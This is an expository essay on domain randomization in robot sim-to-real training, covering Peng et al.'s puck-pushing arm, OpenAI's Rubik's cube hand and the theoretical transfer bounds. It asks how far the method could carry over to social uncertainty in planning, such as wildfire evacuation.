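# Whether domain randomization can extend from physical parameters to social and institutional uncertainty

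## What domain randomization is and what it would mean to randomize a society

Domain randomization trains a decision rule in simulation for use in the real world. Trainers build many versions of the task rather than one exact copy of reality, and give each version different values for the quantities they are unsure of. They look for a rule that works across these versions, hoping that the real task will behave like one more of them. The method comes from robotics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) credits it with contributing to four-legged walking, champion-level drone racing and the dexterity of a robot hand.

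An engineer can list a robot's uncertain quantities, such as weight and friction, and put bounds on them. A planner who wanted to do the same for a society would have to consider whether people will follow an order, how quickly an office will act and who will be in power. Simulation is attractive because real trials of a public measure are expensive, take years or put people in danger. A city cannot repeatedly burn the same suburb to compare evacuation plans, for example. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, give cost, time and hazard as general reasons for using simulated data. *Developing a Discrete-Event Simulator of School Shooter Behavior from VR Data* (2026) makes a similar point about emergencies: virtual reality sessions with human participants are too expensive for the repeated trials that training needs. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) point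 out in *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that planners also have reason to distrust their forecasts of social and economic change. People who argue about AI risk disagree on whether an AI system could rehearse plans for human society in this way.

### A robot arm and a puck

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, wanted a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Their simulator, a program that computes how a system changes from one moment to the next, contained a model of the arm, the puck and the table. The policy is the decision rule that maps what the robot has observed to its next action. Here it took in the positions and speeds of the joints and the puck, and gave out target angles for the arm's seven joints. (The word has nothing to do with a government's measures, for which the term is public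 policy.)

A parameter is a quantity in the simulator that the trainers can vary, and its range is the set of values they draw from. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters. The puck's mass ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 kg, its friction from 0.1 to 5, and the table's height from 73 to 77 cm. They also randomized the time between actions. At the start of each practice run, which lasted about four seconds, the program drew new values and held most of them fixed until the run ended. Training adjusted the policy to raise its average score over all the draws.

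The next test used the real arm, which the simulator matched rather poorly. A policy trained in a single, unvaried simulator failed in all 10 trials. A policy trained in the randomized simulators reached the target in 67% of 12 trials, and one that also had a memory of the run so far did so in 89% of 28. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0% and 89%.

The sim-to-real gap is how much worse a policy made in simulation does in reality than the best policy for reality would. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, define it by a subtraction, which in simplified notation is

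gap(π) = V(π\*) − V(π)

where π is the policy from simulation, π\* is the best possible policy for the real task, and V is the expected total score, measured in the real world both times. The comparison is with the best achievable result, which nobody may know. The arm with a memory succeeded 91% of the time in simulation and 89% in reality, so it lost little in the move. How far 89% lies below the best that any policy could do with that arm is a separate matter. (Some authors, Liu and David among them, use the same phrase for the mismatch between simulator and world.)

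### The same form for a city

Suppose a city wants a plan for evacuating its hillside districts in a wildfire. It does not know what share of residents will obey an order, how long an agency will take to act, or whether the fire department and the sheriff's office will share information. This problem can take the same form as the arm's. The city's ranges are illustrative.

| | Robot arm | Evacuation |
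|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Arm, puck and table | Fire, roads, households and two agencies |
| Policy | From joint and puck positions to the next joint angles | From fire and traffic reports to the next order or road closure |
| Parameters and ranges | Puck mass 0.1–0.4 kg; friction 0.1–5; table height 73–77 cm | Residents who obey 10–95%; delay 1–10 hours; agencies share information, yes or no |
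| Score | Puck within 7 cm of the target | Share of residents out of danger before the fire arrives |

Past fires give some guide to the ranges. Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, measured how far the number of Facebook users fell in each 2.4-kilometre square during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. They treated this fall as compliance, and it ranged from 0 to 95%. The lowest figures include distant zones that were only under a warning, so compliance with orders probably varied less. The delay in issuing orders also varied widely within a single fire. The Eaton fire started at 6:18 p.m. East Altadena received its evacuation order at 8 p.m., and West Altadena, where 15 of the fire's 17 deaths occurred, received its first order at 3:25 the next morning.

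Researchers already vary such quantities one or two at a time. *Impact of Network Delay and Decision Imperfections in IoT Assisted Cruise Ship* (2023) simulated passengers leaving a ship, varying the chance that a person goes the wrong way and the delay in the guidance system. The delay did more harm. The method can also be applied outside physical systems. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents that operate software tools, replacing sensor noise with garbled text and faulty motors with failed tool calls.

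### Four kinds of social uncertainty

The compliance rate and the delay are the closest social equivalents to mass and friction, and they can be randomized over a range without being redefined. Both have natural units, investigators can measure them after a fire, and every value between the bounds makes sense.

Which party governs can't be drawn from a range, since there is no value halfway between two parties. The same goes for whether the two agencies share information, if the answer is a plain yes or no. A planner can still list the known alternatives and let the program draw one. Robot trainers can do this too. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) remark in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* that their way of widening ranges would also work for a list of object shapes. But a political alternative seldom changes only one thing. A new governing party may bring new agency heads,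 a different budget and worse relations with the sheriff, and the planner has to write all of that into the version.

Rules of behaviour, such as how a household responds to an evacuation order, fit domain randomization much less well. *Agent-based models of social behaviour and communication in evacuations* (2023) reviewed 70 articles on evacuation simulations and sorted the social interactions in them into eight types. In the simplest type, simulated people only avoid bumping into each other, while in the most complex they influence one another according to how close their ties are. Each type requires different code, so changing a parameter can't turn one into another. A planner could choose among the eight at random, but that would cover only the kinds of interaction modellers have already thought to program.

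Data on real people predict some behaviour better than others. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) predicted how people would travel from household characteristics, but it predicted poorly when they would leave, which it attributes to influences of the moment that surveys do not capture. Departure time probably matters more for an evacuation plan. One way around this problem is to take the behaviour from people instead of writing rules for it. The school-shooter simulator draws on what participants did in virtual reality, and the differences among them supply the variation. That variation is limited to how those participants behaved in the experiment.

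Finally, domain randomization cannot cover possibilities nobody has listed, because a program cannot sample from them. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) observes that decision-makers are often unaware of the possible actions and outcomes. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) rejects accounting for missing possibilities with a discount, such as treating every conclusion as half as likely as before, because they need not resemble the listed ones and nobody knows how many there are.

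### What has to hold for the rehearsal to carry over

Everything so far depends on coverage, the condition that reality behaves like at least one of the simulated versions. Chen and colleagues assume in their mathematics that one version in the set is the real world and that the trainers do not know which. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) state a practical rule in *RMA* that the situations in training should encompass what the robot will meet. A simulated version can behave like reality without looking like it. The four-legged robot in *RMA* had never met sand, mud or stairs in simulation, only rough ground with varying friction, loads and motor strength. It crossed real sand and mud without a fall and got down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts.

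Widening every range is the obvious way to secure coverage, but it can hurt performance. Tiboni and colleagues trained an arm to push a box in a simulation with 17 variable parameters. The real arm succeeded 13% of the time after training without any variation, and never after training on the widest ranges from the start. It succeeded 60% of the time when the ranges were widened only as fast as the policy could handle. A city that varies compliance from 0 to 100% and delay from minutes to days may likewise find that no plan does well, or that the only workable plan is to order everybody out at the first smoke.

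Widening the parameter ranges cannot fix structural error, which is a fault in the simulator's equations or list of variables that no parameter setting can correct. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a controller to swing up a pendulum on a motorized cart. It worked in simulation, but in the laboratory it reversed the motor so violently that a plastic wheel slipped and broke within about two seconds. Their equations had no term for a slipping wheel, so no choice of masses or motor constants would have shown the danger. The version that finally worked varied three motor parameters and also used a filter to smooth the commands, which they added after seeing the real cart fail.

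Structural error is harder to notice in a social simulator. *Effects of Data Resolution and Human Behavior on Large Scale Evacuation Simulations* (2015) describes earlier studies that conflict on whether drivers' compliance matters. Some found that it affects how efficiently an area empties, while one from 2007 found no significant difference between full compliance with assigned routes and none. Different places and road networks may explain part of the conflict. If differences between the simulators' equations explain the rest, a planner who varies compliance inside one simulator will not discover that. Even roboticists, who have good physics models, list simulated humans as a weak point. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually reduce people to set movements and basic reactions, and warn that a policy can learn to exploit these errors.

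A policy can treat versions differently by adapting during use, which means adjusting to the version it is in based on what it observes while running. The arm did this with its memory, and Kumar and colleagues' robot did it by estimating its conditions from the last half second of its own movement. A city could also adapt, by counting cars in the first hour and sending buses where few have left, but it would have far less information. The robot got 50 readings in half a second, whereas the Facebook data came in eight-hour blocks, longer than the time between the two Altadena orders. Traffic sensors report faster, but they cover few rural roads.

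A reacting environment is one whose behaviour changes because of the policy applied to it. A population under orders is a clear case, whereas a puck weighs the same however the arm pushes it. In the simulations of *The coupled spread of information and potential-driven motion in evacuating agent populations* (2026), people who have heard a warning pass it on as they move. Guided routes brought more people to safety than unguided flight, but they also left more people who never heard the warning. In Los Angeles, Jiang and colleagues found that late and night-time orders were associated with lower compliance, though their data cannot separate the effect of the hour from other differences between neighbourhoods. If the hour matters, compliance is partly a product of the plan, and a program that draws compliance and delay independently will produce towns that could not exist, such as one where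 nearly everybody leaves promptly on an order at three in the morning. Compliance, which looked like a quantity with natural units, then depends on a rule of behaviour that the planner has to write.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Sampling a variable at random requires a probability distribution. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (2023) explains that an analyst can estimate this distribution from several observations of the variable, and reserves the term "deep uncertainty" for variables whose statistical behaviour is unknown. In public planning, the term is broader. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* applies it where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or which outcomes matter and how much.

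The choice of plan can depend on invented odds. Suppose plan A gets 95% of residents out if the two agencies share information and 50% if they do not, while plan B gets 75% and 72% out. If there is a 50% chance that the agencies share information, B is slightly better on average. If the chance is 60%, A is better by about three points. A planner with no basis for either probability can still simulate many versions, but ask which plan does acceptably in all of them instead of averaging the results. If acceptable means getting at least 70% of residents out, the answer is B. A plan is robust if it does acceptably across many simulated versions, even though it may not be the best in any of them. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) adds that such a plan should stay adaptable as conditions change.

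Where odds exist, it still makes sense to use them. A fire department with decades of records on its own delays, for example, should use those records to set the odds. Writers on the subject often cite the economist Frank Knight for the view that probability has no place where uncertainty is unmeasurable, but *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) warns that the reasons for refusing to put numbers on uncertainty are often unsound.

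Disagreement about which outcomes matter most is a different problem because it concerns the score, not the simulator. Some residents may want the plan that evacuates the most people, while others may want the one that reaches people without cars first. A program could randomize the score too, but a policy trained on the average would be a compromise that neither group had accepted. The city would do better to train and compare plans under each score separately, and let whoever is accountable for the decision choose between them.

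## What randomization achieved on robots, and how

Nearly all the direct evidence that domain randomization works comes from robots. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 to vary slightly every simulator feature that has a basis in reality and to vary completely every feature that has none. The method became popular after 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, applied it to neural networks, first for vision and then for movement.

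Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from one camera picture. They trained it only on simulated pictures, in which they varied the lights, the camera's position and the clutter on the table, and covered every surface with random colours, gradients or checks, with no attempt at realism. The network's error averaged about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam pictures of eight simple shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures, so some of the sim-to-real gap remained.

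The first well-known result for movement was the puck-pushing arm of Peng and colleagues. In further trials, its success depended heavily on which parameters they varied in training. The arm succeeded 89% of the time when they varied everything, 64% when they fixed the masses of its segments, 29% when they fixed the time between actions, and 25% when they left out sensor noise. An engineer choosing parameters by intuition would probably start with mass, but timing and noise mattered more here.

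### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

The most ambitious early test was a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) used a commercial five-fingered hand. Ordinary software chose which faces to turn, so the policy only had to handle the cube. It used two kinds of move, a quarter turn of the top face and a flip of the whole cube to bring another face to the top. About twelve times a second, it received the positions of the fingertips and the cube and set the next movement of 20 joints. A separate neural network estimated the cube's position from three cameras. In training, the policy earned 5 points for completing a move and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

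OpenAI's earlier system, built in 2018, turned a plain block to requested positions. Its designers spent months setting the randomization ranges by hand, going back and forth between the simulator and the robot. The policy achieved a median of 13 successes in a row, but when Akkaya and colleagues reran it in 2019, the median was 2, presumably because the equipment had changed. The hand-set ranges had produced a policy that fitted the robot in only one condition, and repeating the tuning after each repair would have been slow.

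### How the ranges widened themselves

Akkaya and colleagues replaced the manual work with automatic domain randomization, a procedure that sets each range according to how well the policy copes:

1. The program starts from one simulation, calibrated against the real hand. Every range has zero width.
2. It picks one parameter at random and fixes it at the upper or lower edge of its current range. It draws all the other parameters from their ranges as usual.
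3. It runs the policy in this version and records the number of successful moves, up to 50.
4. Once it has 240 results for the same edge, it averages them. If the average is 20 or more, it moves that edge outward by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the edge inward. Otherwise the edge stays where it is.
5. It repeats this for as long as training lasts. About half of the simulated runs test edges in this way, while the other half draw every parameter from its range, and the policy learns from both.

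Gravity, for example, started at its true value of 9.8 m/s² and eventually ranged from 6 to 14 m/s². The width of the simulated Rubik's cube came to vary from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, its mass from 36 to 158 g, and the time between actions from 0.05 to 0.13 seconds.

OpenAI knew the strength of gravity but widened its range in simulation because the policy could handle it, and the extra variety was supposed to make the policy more adaptable. The final range therefore shows what the policy can handle, not what the world is like, which matters for any use of the procedure outside robotics. Suppose a city widened its range for evacuation compliance in this way and stopped at a lower limit of 40% because no plan worked below that. The planners would have learned where their plans fail, but they still wouldn't know whether compliance in the next fire will be 30%.

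Like any form of domain randomization, the automatic procedure cannot vary effects that the simulator does not model. Akkaya and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a small neural network, with new random weights for each run, that pushed the simulated cube and distorted the commands to the joints. The automatic procedure controlled the strength of these disturbances. In simulated tests, random networks worked better than opponents trained to make the policy fail, and the team attributed this to the random networks' greater variety.

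This remedy suits a robot hand because most mechanical faults, whatever their cause, produce an unexpected force or movement. Random forces and movements can therefore stand in for many faults that nobody has listed. It is much less clear what a planner could randomize to stand in for an unlisted political event.

### Results with the block

Akkaya and colleagues first tested the procedure on the block, with 10 real trials per policy. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop or a timeout. They measured the overall width of the ranges by an average of logarithms,

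H = (1/d) Σ ln(bᵢ − aᵢ)

where d is the number of parameters, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the lower and upper edges of the i-th range on the program's internal scale. If every range doubles in width, H rises by 0.69. The table converts H into widths relative to the narrowest automatic set.

| Policy | Relative width of ranges | Training time | Mean successes in simulation | Median successes on the real hand |
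|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | at most 1.7 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | 1 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | 2.1 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 2.7 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 3.3 | longer, with more computing | 45.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | 3.6 | longer, with more computing | 46.7 | 42 |

Real-world performance rose with the width of the ranges, but so did training time, so their effects can't be separated using the table. The fairest comparison is between the hand-set policy, with a median of 1, and the large automatic one, with a median of 11.5. They had the same training time and the same settings apart from the ranges. But the automatic ranges were not only wider. They also grew gradually, and nobody had retuned the hand-set ranges for the changed equipment.

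Widening the randomization ranges gradually seems to help in its own right. Akkaya and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, and those trained on wider ranges took longer to learn. They ran this comparison only in simulation.

The hand-set policy scored slightly better in simulation than the large automatic one (first and fourth rows) but then failed on the real hand. The simulated test drew its versions from ranges very similar to those the hand-set policy had trained on, so it mostly measured how well that policy had learned its own training set.

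### Results with the cube

Each cube policy also had 10 real trials, all with the same scramble. The hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier for the staff to set up correctly. The full sequence took 43 moves (26 quarter turns and 17 flips), and half was counted as 22 moves.

The best policy completed half the sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. In these trials, sensors built into the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the cameras had to supply the angles as well, the same policy completed half the sequence in 20% of trials and never finished it. The cube in those trials was still not standard, because the team had cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the cameras could tell which way it pointed.

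Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%, so the 20% figure is very rough. The test was unusually hard, though, because 26 quarter turns is the most that any scrambled cube needs and almost all need fewer.

After two weeks of training, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 moves and the one with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. Neither ever got halfway, and only the policies that trained for months did. The automatic ranges were useful mainly because they kept making the task harder over a long training run.

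Randomization made the clearest difference to vision. A vision network trained without it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, which made it useless. Training with randomization raised the simulation error slightly, to 6.5°, but cut the real-world error to 7.8°.

### What else the hand needed

The team also had to correct the simulator. When they sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, the joint positions visibly differed. One cause was a structural error in the old simulator, which bent the last two joints of each finger by roughly the same amount. In the real hand, a tendon links these joints and, as in a human hand, the segment nearer the palm bends first. Akkaya and colleagues added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers, then adjusted the parameters until the simulated movements came close to the recorded ones.

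The team tested policies from the old and corrected simulators on a simplified cube with most of its movements locked, again with 10 real trials per policy. The policy from the old simulator averaged 4.8 face turns, and the policy from the corrected one averaged 14.3. The corrected simulator included both the new tendon and the new parameter values, so the contribution of each is unknown. Still, the gain came from better knowledge of the hand, which the team was able to get because it could make the hand repeat any movement. A planner can't apply the same action to a city and its model at will and compare the results.

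The team treated the cube differently from the hand. A real cube has springs, plastic tabs and some give between its pieces. They matched these only roughly, to get a plausible starting point, and relied on randomization to cover the remaining differences between the simulated cube and the real one.

The cube policy trained for several months on 64 GPUs and more than 29,000 CPU cores, accumulating about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team kept changing the simulator, the training method and the network during that time.

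The team trained the policy without real movement data, but the real hand also needed constant attention and frequent testing. They made its tendons last longer, set the limits on motor force manually after automatic methods proved worse at preventing breakage, and built a monitoring system to catch broken parts during a trial. The published comparisons alone took about 140 trials on the real hand.

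### Adaptation during use

The hand's policy had a memory, like the best puck-pushing policy. Akkaya and colleagues expected that, with enough variety in training, the policy would have to work out which version of the simulation it was in, because no single way of moving would suit every version. Nobody programmed it to estimate friction or size. Chen and colleagues have since proved that memory matters for this kind of transfer.

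To check, the team ran 10,000 simulated trials and timed each flip of the cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Erasing the policy's memory after the tenth flip made the policy slow again, although the physics had not changed. Randomly changing the physics in the middle of a trial also slowed the policy and caused more failures for a while. When the team disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then declined, but never to the level of an intact hand.

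The timings include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, the hardest versions would have dropped out early, and the average would have improved even if the policy had learned nothing.

In a second test, the team trained a small separate network to predict, from the policy's memory alone, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of a run and more than 80% correct within seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50 and 60%, where chance is 50%. The team suggests that mass matters less to a policy that turns the cube slowly and carefully. If so, the policy mainly remembered information it needed for the task.

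All of this evidence comes from simulation. On the real hand, the team tried disturbances that were not part of training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several turns and flips under each condition. Nobody counted successes and failures, so we know the policy could cope with such disturbances but not how often. In a better-measured test, Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, and their arm succeeded 91% of the time, about the same as without it.

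These disturbances were new, but their effects were probably familiar. A glove changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and both had varied in training. The results are good evidence that a policy can handle an unfamiliar cause with familiar effects, but much weaker evidence that it can handle disturbances whose effects are also unfamiliar.

### Measuring first and randomizing the rest

The 2019 results are dated, and roboticists now seldom rely on randomization alone. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), which surveys work up to November 2026, describes randomization, fitting the simulator to real data, and adaptation during use as complementary methods. Its example of the limits of randomization is a four-legged robot from 2018. Varying the robot's physics in simulation was not enough to make it walk in reality. Its designers first had to improve their model of the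 motors, and then randomized only what was still uncertain.

Other teams have replaced hand-written motor equations with a neural network, or used recordings of the real robot to adjust the ranges until simulated runs resemble real ones. Language models can now also propose ranges, and in one system their proposals matched those of human designers. But He and Xu describe the choice of ranges as "largely empirical", meaning people still find them mostly by trial and error.

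*Physical AI* (2026) divides the work in the same way, with measurement reducing the uncertainty it can and the policy tolerating the rest. *Point Bridge* (2026) notes that setting ranges and measuring the real system both take a lot of manual effort, and points to recent work that trains on a mixture of simulated and real data instead. Measurements also go out of date. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, temperature and falling battery voltage among the effects that simulators tend to leave out, so even a well-measured robot needs a policy with some tolerance.

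The evidence for these practices is weaker than the number of papers suggests. He and Xu graded 185 claims that knowledge had carried over from one robot setting to another, including many that did not involve simulators. In 145 of them, the experiment isolated the factor credited with the improvement. Only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

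### The cost of ranges that are too wide

*Physical AI* warns that overly broad randomization ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures that occur in deployment. For example, a robot trained to hold both slippery and sticky cubes, but unable to tell which it has, will grip hard and move slowly with both. Training for the worst cases also makes policies more cautious. He and Xu consider that worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure would have serious consequences, and wasteful otherwise. An evacuation arguably meets both criteria, so a city might reasonably accept more caution than a robot maker would.

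In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues at the humanoid-robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin say that heavy randomization has fallen out of use in favour of careful measurement. Their position paper does not measure the harm from wide randomization ranges.

The claim is too strong for the field as a whole. Ren, Wang and colleagues still rely on randomization in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, where a robot arm catches balls on a flat plate. They simulated up to 200 balls at once, each with its own size, friction and bounce, and made the policy choose one movement for all of them. The real arm caught the ball in 41 of 60 trials, against 8 of 60 for a policy trained on one ball at a time. Before the trials, they had to tune the controller on the real robot until the robot behaved like the simulated one.

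Ren and colleagues also found a practical limit to the variation. If the simulated balls behave too differently, no single movement works for all of them and learning becomes unstable. They expect more trouble with tasks such as throwing, where small differences grow, than with catching, where the plate absorbs them. In social processes, small differences may fade or grow, so a rumour may die out or cause everyone to leave a district.

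Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, directly measured how much a wide randomization range hurts performance, though only in simulation. One simulated pendulum stood in for the real system, with its mass and length hidden from the trainers. They scored policies by adding up penalties, so scores closer to zero are better. A policy trained on values estimated from 50 test runs scored −337, and one based on 10 test runs did almost as well. A policy trained without any measurement, on a wide range that included the true values, scored −749, hardly better than the −771 scored by a policy trained on a wrong guess with no variation.

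In the wide-range case, training covered the pendulums used for testing, but this was not enough for good performance. Rizvi and Tomar argue that a single policy for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. Some of the shortfall may instead come from too little training. They also do not mention giving the policy a memory, which might have let it work out which pendulum it was controlling from how it swung.

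This fits the success of wide ranges on the robot hand. The hand's training started from a calibrated simulator, widened the ranges only as the policy improved, and ran for months, and the policy had a memory. Tiboni and colleagues' box-pushing arm never succeeded when its training began with the widest ranges. Wide ranges seem to work when the policy has time to master them and can find out during use which conditions it is facing.

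Planners could rarely measure first, as robot makers do, because no city can hold ten evacuations to estimate compliance. Rizvi and Tomar found that, without any measurements, wide ranges helped only when the initial guess was far from the truth and did slight harm when it was close. They also gave the trainers the correct equations, and they expect randomization to be more useful when the equations are wrong. A social simulator would probably have wrong equations and few real trials to draw on, a combination their experiment did not test.

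## When training on varied simulations is proved to transfer

Robot experiments show that domain randomization can work, but each one tests a single machine and task. A theorem applies to every problem that meets its assumptions, so a planner can check whether a social problem meets them before building a simulator. The main results come from Chen and colleagues, who also supplied the definition of the sim-to-real gap.

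In the proof, a simulator is a set of Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. Each process has a list of states (the situations that can arise) and a list of actions. For every state and action, it gives a score between 0 and 1 and the probability of each possible next state. All versions in the set share the same states, actions, scores and number of steps, H. They differ only in the probabilities of the next state, as simulations of a heavy puck and a light one would. The trainers know every version completely but don't know which one is the real world, and they use no real data.

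Training looks for the policy with the highest average score over the set:

π_DR = the policy π that maximizes (1/M) Σ Vₘ(π)

where M is the number of versions and Vₘ(π) is the expected total score of policy π in version m. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds this policy exactly, so their results leave out failures that come from too little training. The gap cannot exceed H, because a policy can lose at most one point per step. If the gap grows more slowly than H, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer.

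### A task with 100 steps

Suppose a policy chooses action a or action b at each of 100 steps. Only a earns a point in world A, and only b earns one in world B. Training gives the two worlds equal weight. If the policy can see its points and switch freely, it can try a and change to b if a fails. It then misses no points in A and one point in B, or half a point on average.

This works only with memory. The situation looks the same at every step, so a policy without memory has to follow the same rule every time. If it always chooses a, it loses nothing in A and 100 points in B. If it tosses a coin at each step, it loses about 50 points in either world. Both rules lose 50 points on average across the two worlds, a hundred times the loss with memory. Randomization is also needed, because a policy trained only in A will keep choosing a and lose all 100 points if the real world is B. Chen and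 colleagues prove more generally that randomization and memory together reduce the worst possible loss from order H to order √H when mistakes are reversible, and that neither is enough alone.

### How fast the loss grows

"Order √H" means that the loss grows no faster than a fixed multiple of √H when only the number of steps, H, changes. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results in these terms.

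| Versions in the set | Can the policy recover from mistakes? | Gap | Growth from 100 to 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many, all clearly distinguishable | Yes | at most order log³(H) | 8 times |
| Finitely many, some nearly alike | Yes | at most order √H, up to log factors | 10 times or slightly more |
| Infinitely many, with similar versions giving similar scores | Yes | at most order √H, up to log factors | 10 times or slightly more |
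| Any | No | can be order H, the worst possible | 100 times |

In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell later improved the first bound from log³(H) to log(H), so going from 100 to 10,000 steps only doubles it. The √H rate can't be improved much, because Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy there is a set of versions, and a choice of the real one, for which its loss is at least order √H.

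The policy with the best average over all M versions, π_DR, also does well in the one version that is real. The proof starts with a simpler policy that first identifies which version it is in. It takes two candidate versions, repeatedly tries the action whose results differ most between them, and discards the less likely candidate. It repeats this until one candidate is left, then follows the best policy for that version. Suppose this simpler policy loses at most C points in every version, compared with the best policy for that version. Since π_DR has the best average, its average loss is also at most C, and its losses over all M versions add up to at most MC. No loss can be negative, so π_DR loses at most MC in any single version, including the real one.

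The factor M makes these guarantees weak for short tasks. The full bound for distinguishable versions contains M³, which is 8,000 for only 20 versions, while a policy can lose at most 100 points in 100 steps. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that. The bound is informative for tasks with very many steps. The robot hand that solved the Rubik's cube made over 40,000 decisions an hour, whereas a government that revises a measure once a year makes 100 in a century.

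If friction can take any value in a continuous range, such as 0.1 to 5, training will never draw exactly the real value, so the theorem relies on draws that come close to it. The bound is divided by the probability of such a draw, so it grows as close draws become rarer. If a tenth of each range counts as close, a simulator with three independent parameters draws values that are all close to the real ones once in 1,000 runs, and one with ten parameters does so once in ten billion. This may partly explain why wide ranges can hurt a policy even when they include the real values.

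Xu and Tran wrote in June 2026 that, to their knowledge, every bound on the gap requires a finite list of actions, which excludes most robot control. But there is at least one exception for linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated the weights from N real experiments and randomized around the estimate, over a region that shrinks as N grows. The loss compared with the best controller then falls in proportion to 1/N, the best rate any method can reach. A controller designed as if the estimate were exact reaches the same rate. With few experiments, designing for the worst case in the region worked better, because it kept the system stable despite a rough estimate. Planners usually have few experiments, so this favours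 robust plans, though few social systems are linear.

### Coverage

In the 100-step task, suppose the real world is C, where only a third action, c, earns points. The trainers did not know about c, so it is not in the simulator. The policy tries a and b, but neither earns points, so it misses all 100. Its memory does not help because it has no other action to try.

Listing C would have done the trainers very little harm, because a policy that tries a, b and c in turn loses 0, 1 or 2 points, an average of one. A planner should therefore list many possibilities, as long as mistakes do little harm.

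A policy can transfer poorly even when the training set includes the real world. Chen and colleagues construct a set of simulations in which one action always earns half a point per step. A second action earns a full point in one version and less than a quarter of a point in every other. For a task of 100 steps, their set has 405 versions. Trying the second action once loses more than a quarter of a point in each of 404 versions, or over 101 points in total, and can gain at most 50 points in the remaining one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it. If the exceptional version is the real world, that policy earns only 50 of a possible 100 points.

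The failure in this example comes from averaging. A planner who minimized the largest loss in any version, instead of the average loss, would try the second action once and lose less than half a point. Planners who care about rare but serious possibilities should therefore give them extra weight or minimize the largest loss, because a uniform draw can produce the same plan as leaving those possibilities out.

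Fickinger and colleagues analyse what happens when no version matches reality. Their bound on the loss then has an extra term, which their proof puts at

2H²Δ

where Δ is the largest error, over all states and actions, in the simulator's probabilities for what comes next. Over 100 steps, an error of half a percentage point is enough for this term to reach 100, the entire score. To keep it below 10 points, the error would have to stay under 0.05 percentage points. This is a worst case, in which small errors build up, and many real errors partly cancel out or affect states that the policy never visits. Still, no social simulator has probabilities that accurate, so the theorem cannot certify a plan made with one.

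Simulations come closest to covering a social problem when it is narrow and has happened many times. An ambulance service deciding where its vehicles should wait has years of records on when and where people call. A city that has never evacuated its hillside districts has to base its simulations on what happened in other cities, and a government considering a new kind of tax may have no earlier cases to use. Data would be needed to establish how often planners' lists leave out something that later matters.

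### Telling the versions apart

The fastest rates require any two versions to differ clearly in the results of at least one action. In worlds A and B, one try is enough to tell them apart. Suppose instead that the right action earns a point 55% of the time and the wrong one 45% of the time. After 100 tries of one action, chance typically shifts the observed success rate by about five percentage points, so the policy can barely tell the two worlds apart before the task ends. But it can't lose much, since choosing wrongly at all 100 steps loses only 10 points on average.

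The √H rate comes from differences between versions that are just too small to detect in the time available. A larger difference soon becomes apparent, and a tiny one hardly matters. A difference at the threshold causes the greatest loss, about 1/√H per step. Over H steps, this adds up to about √H, or 10 points for 100 steps and 100 points for 10,000.

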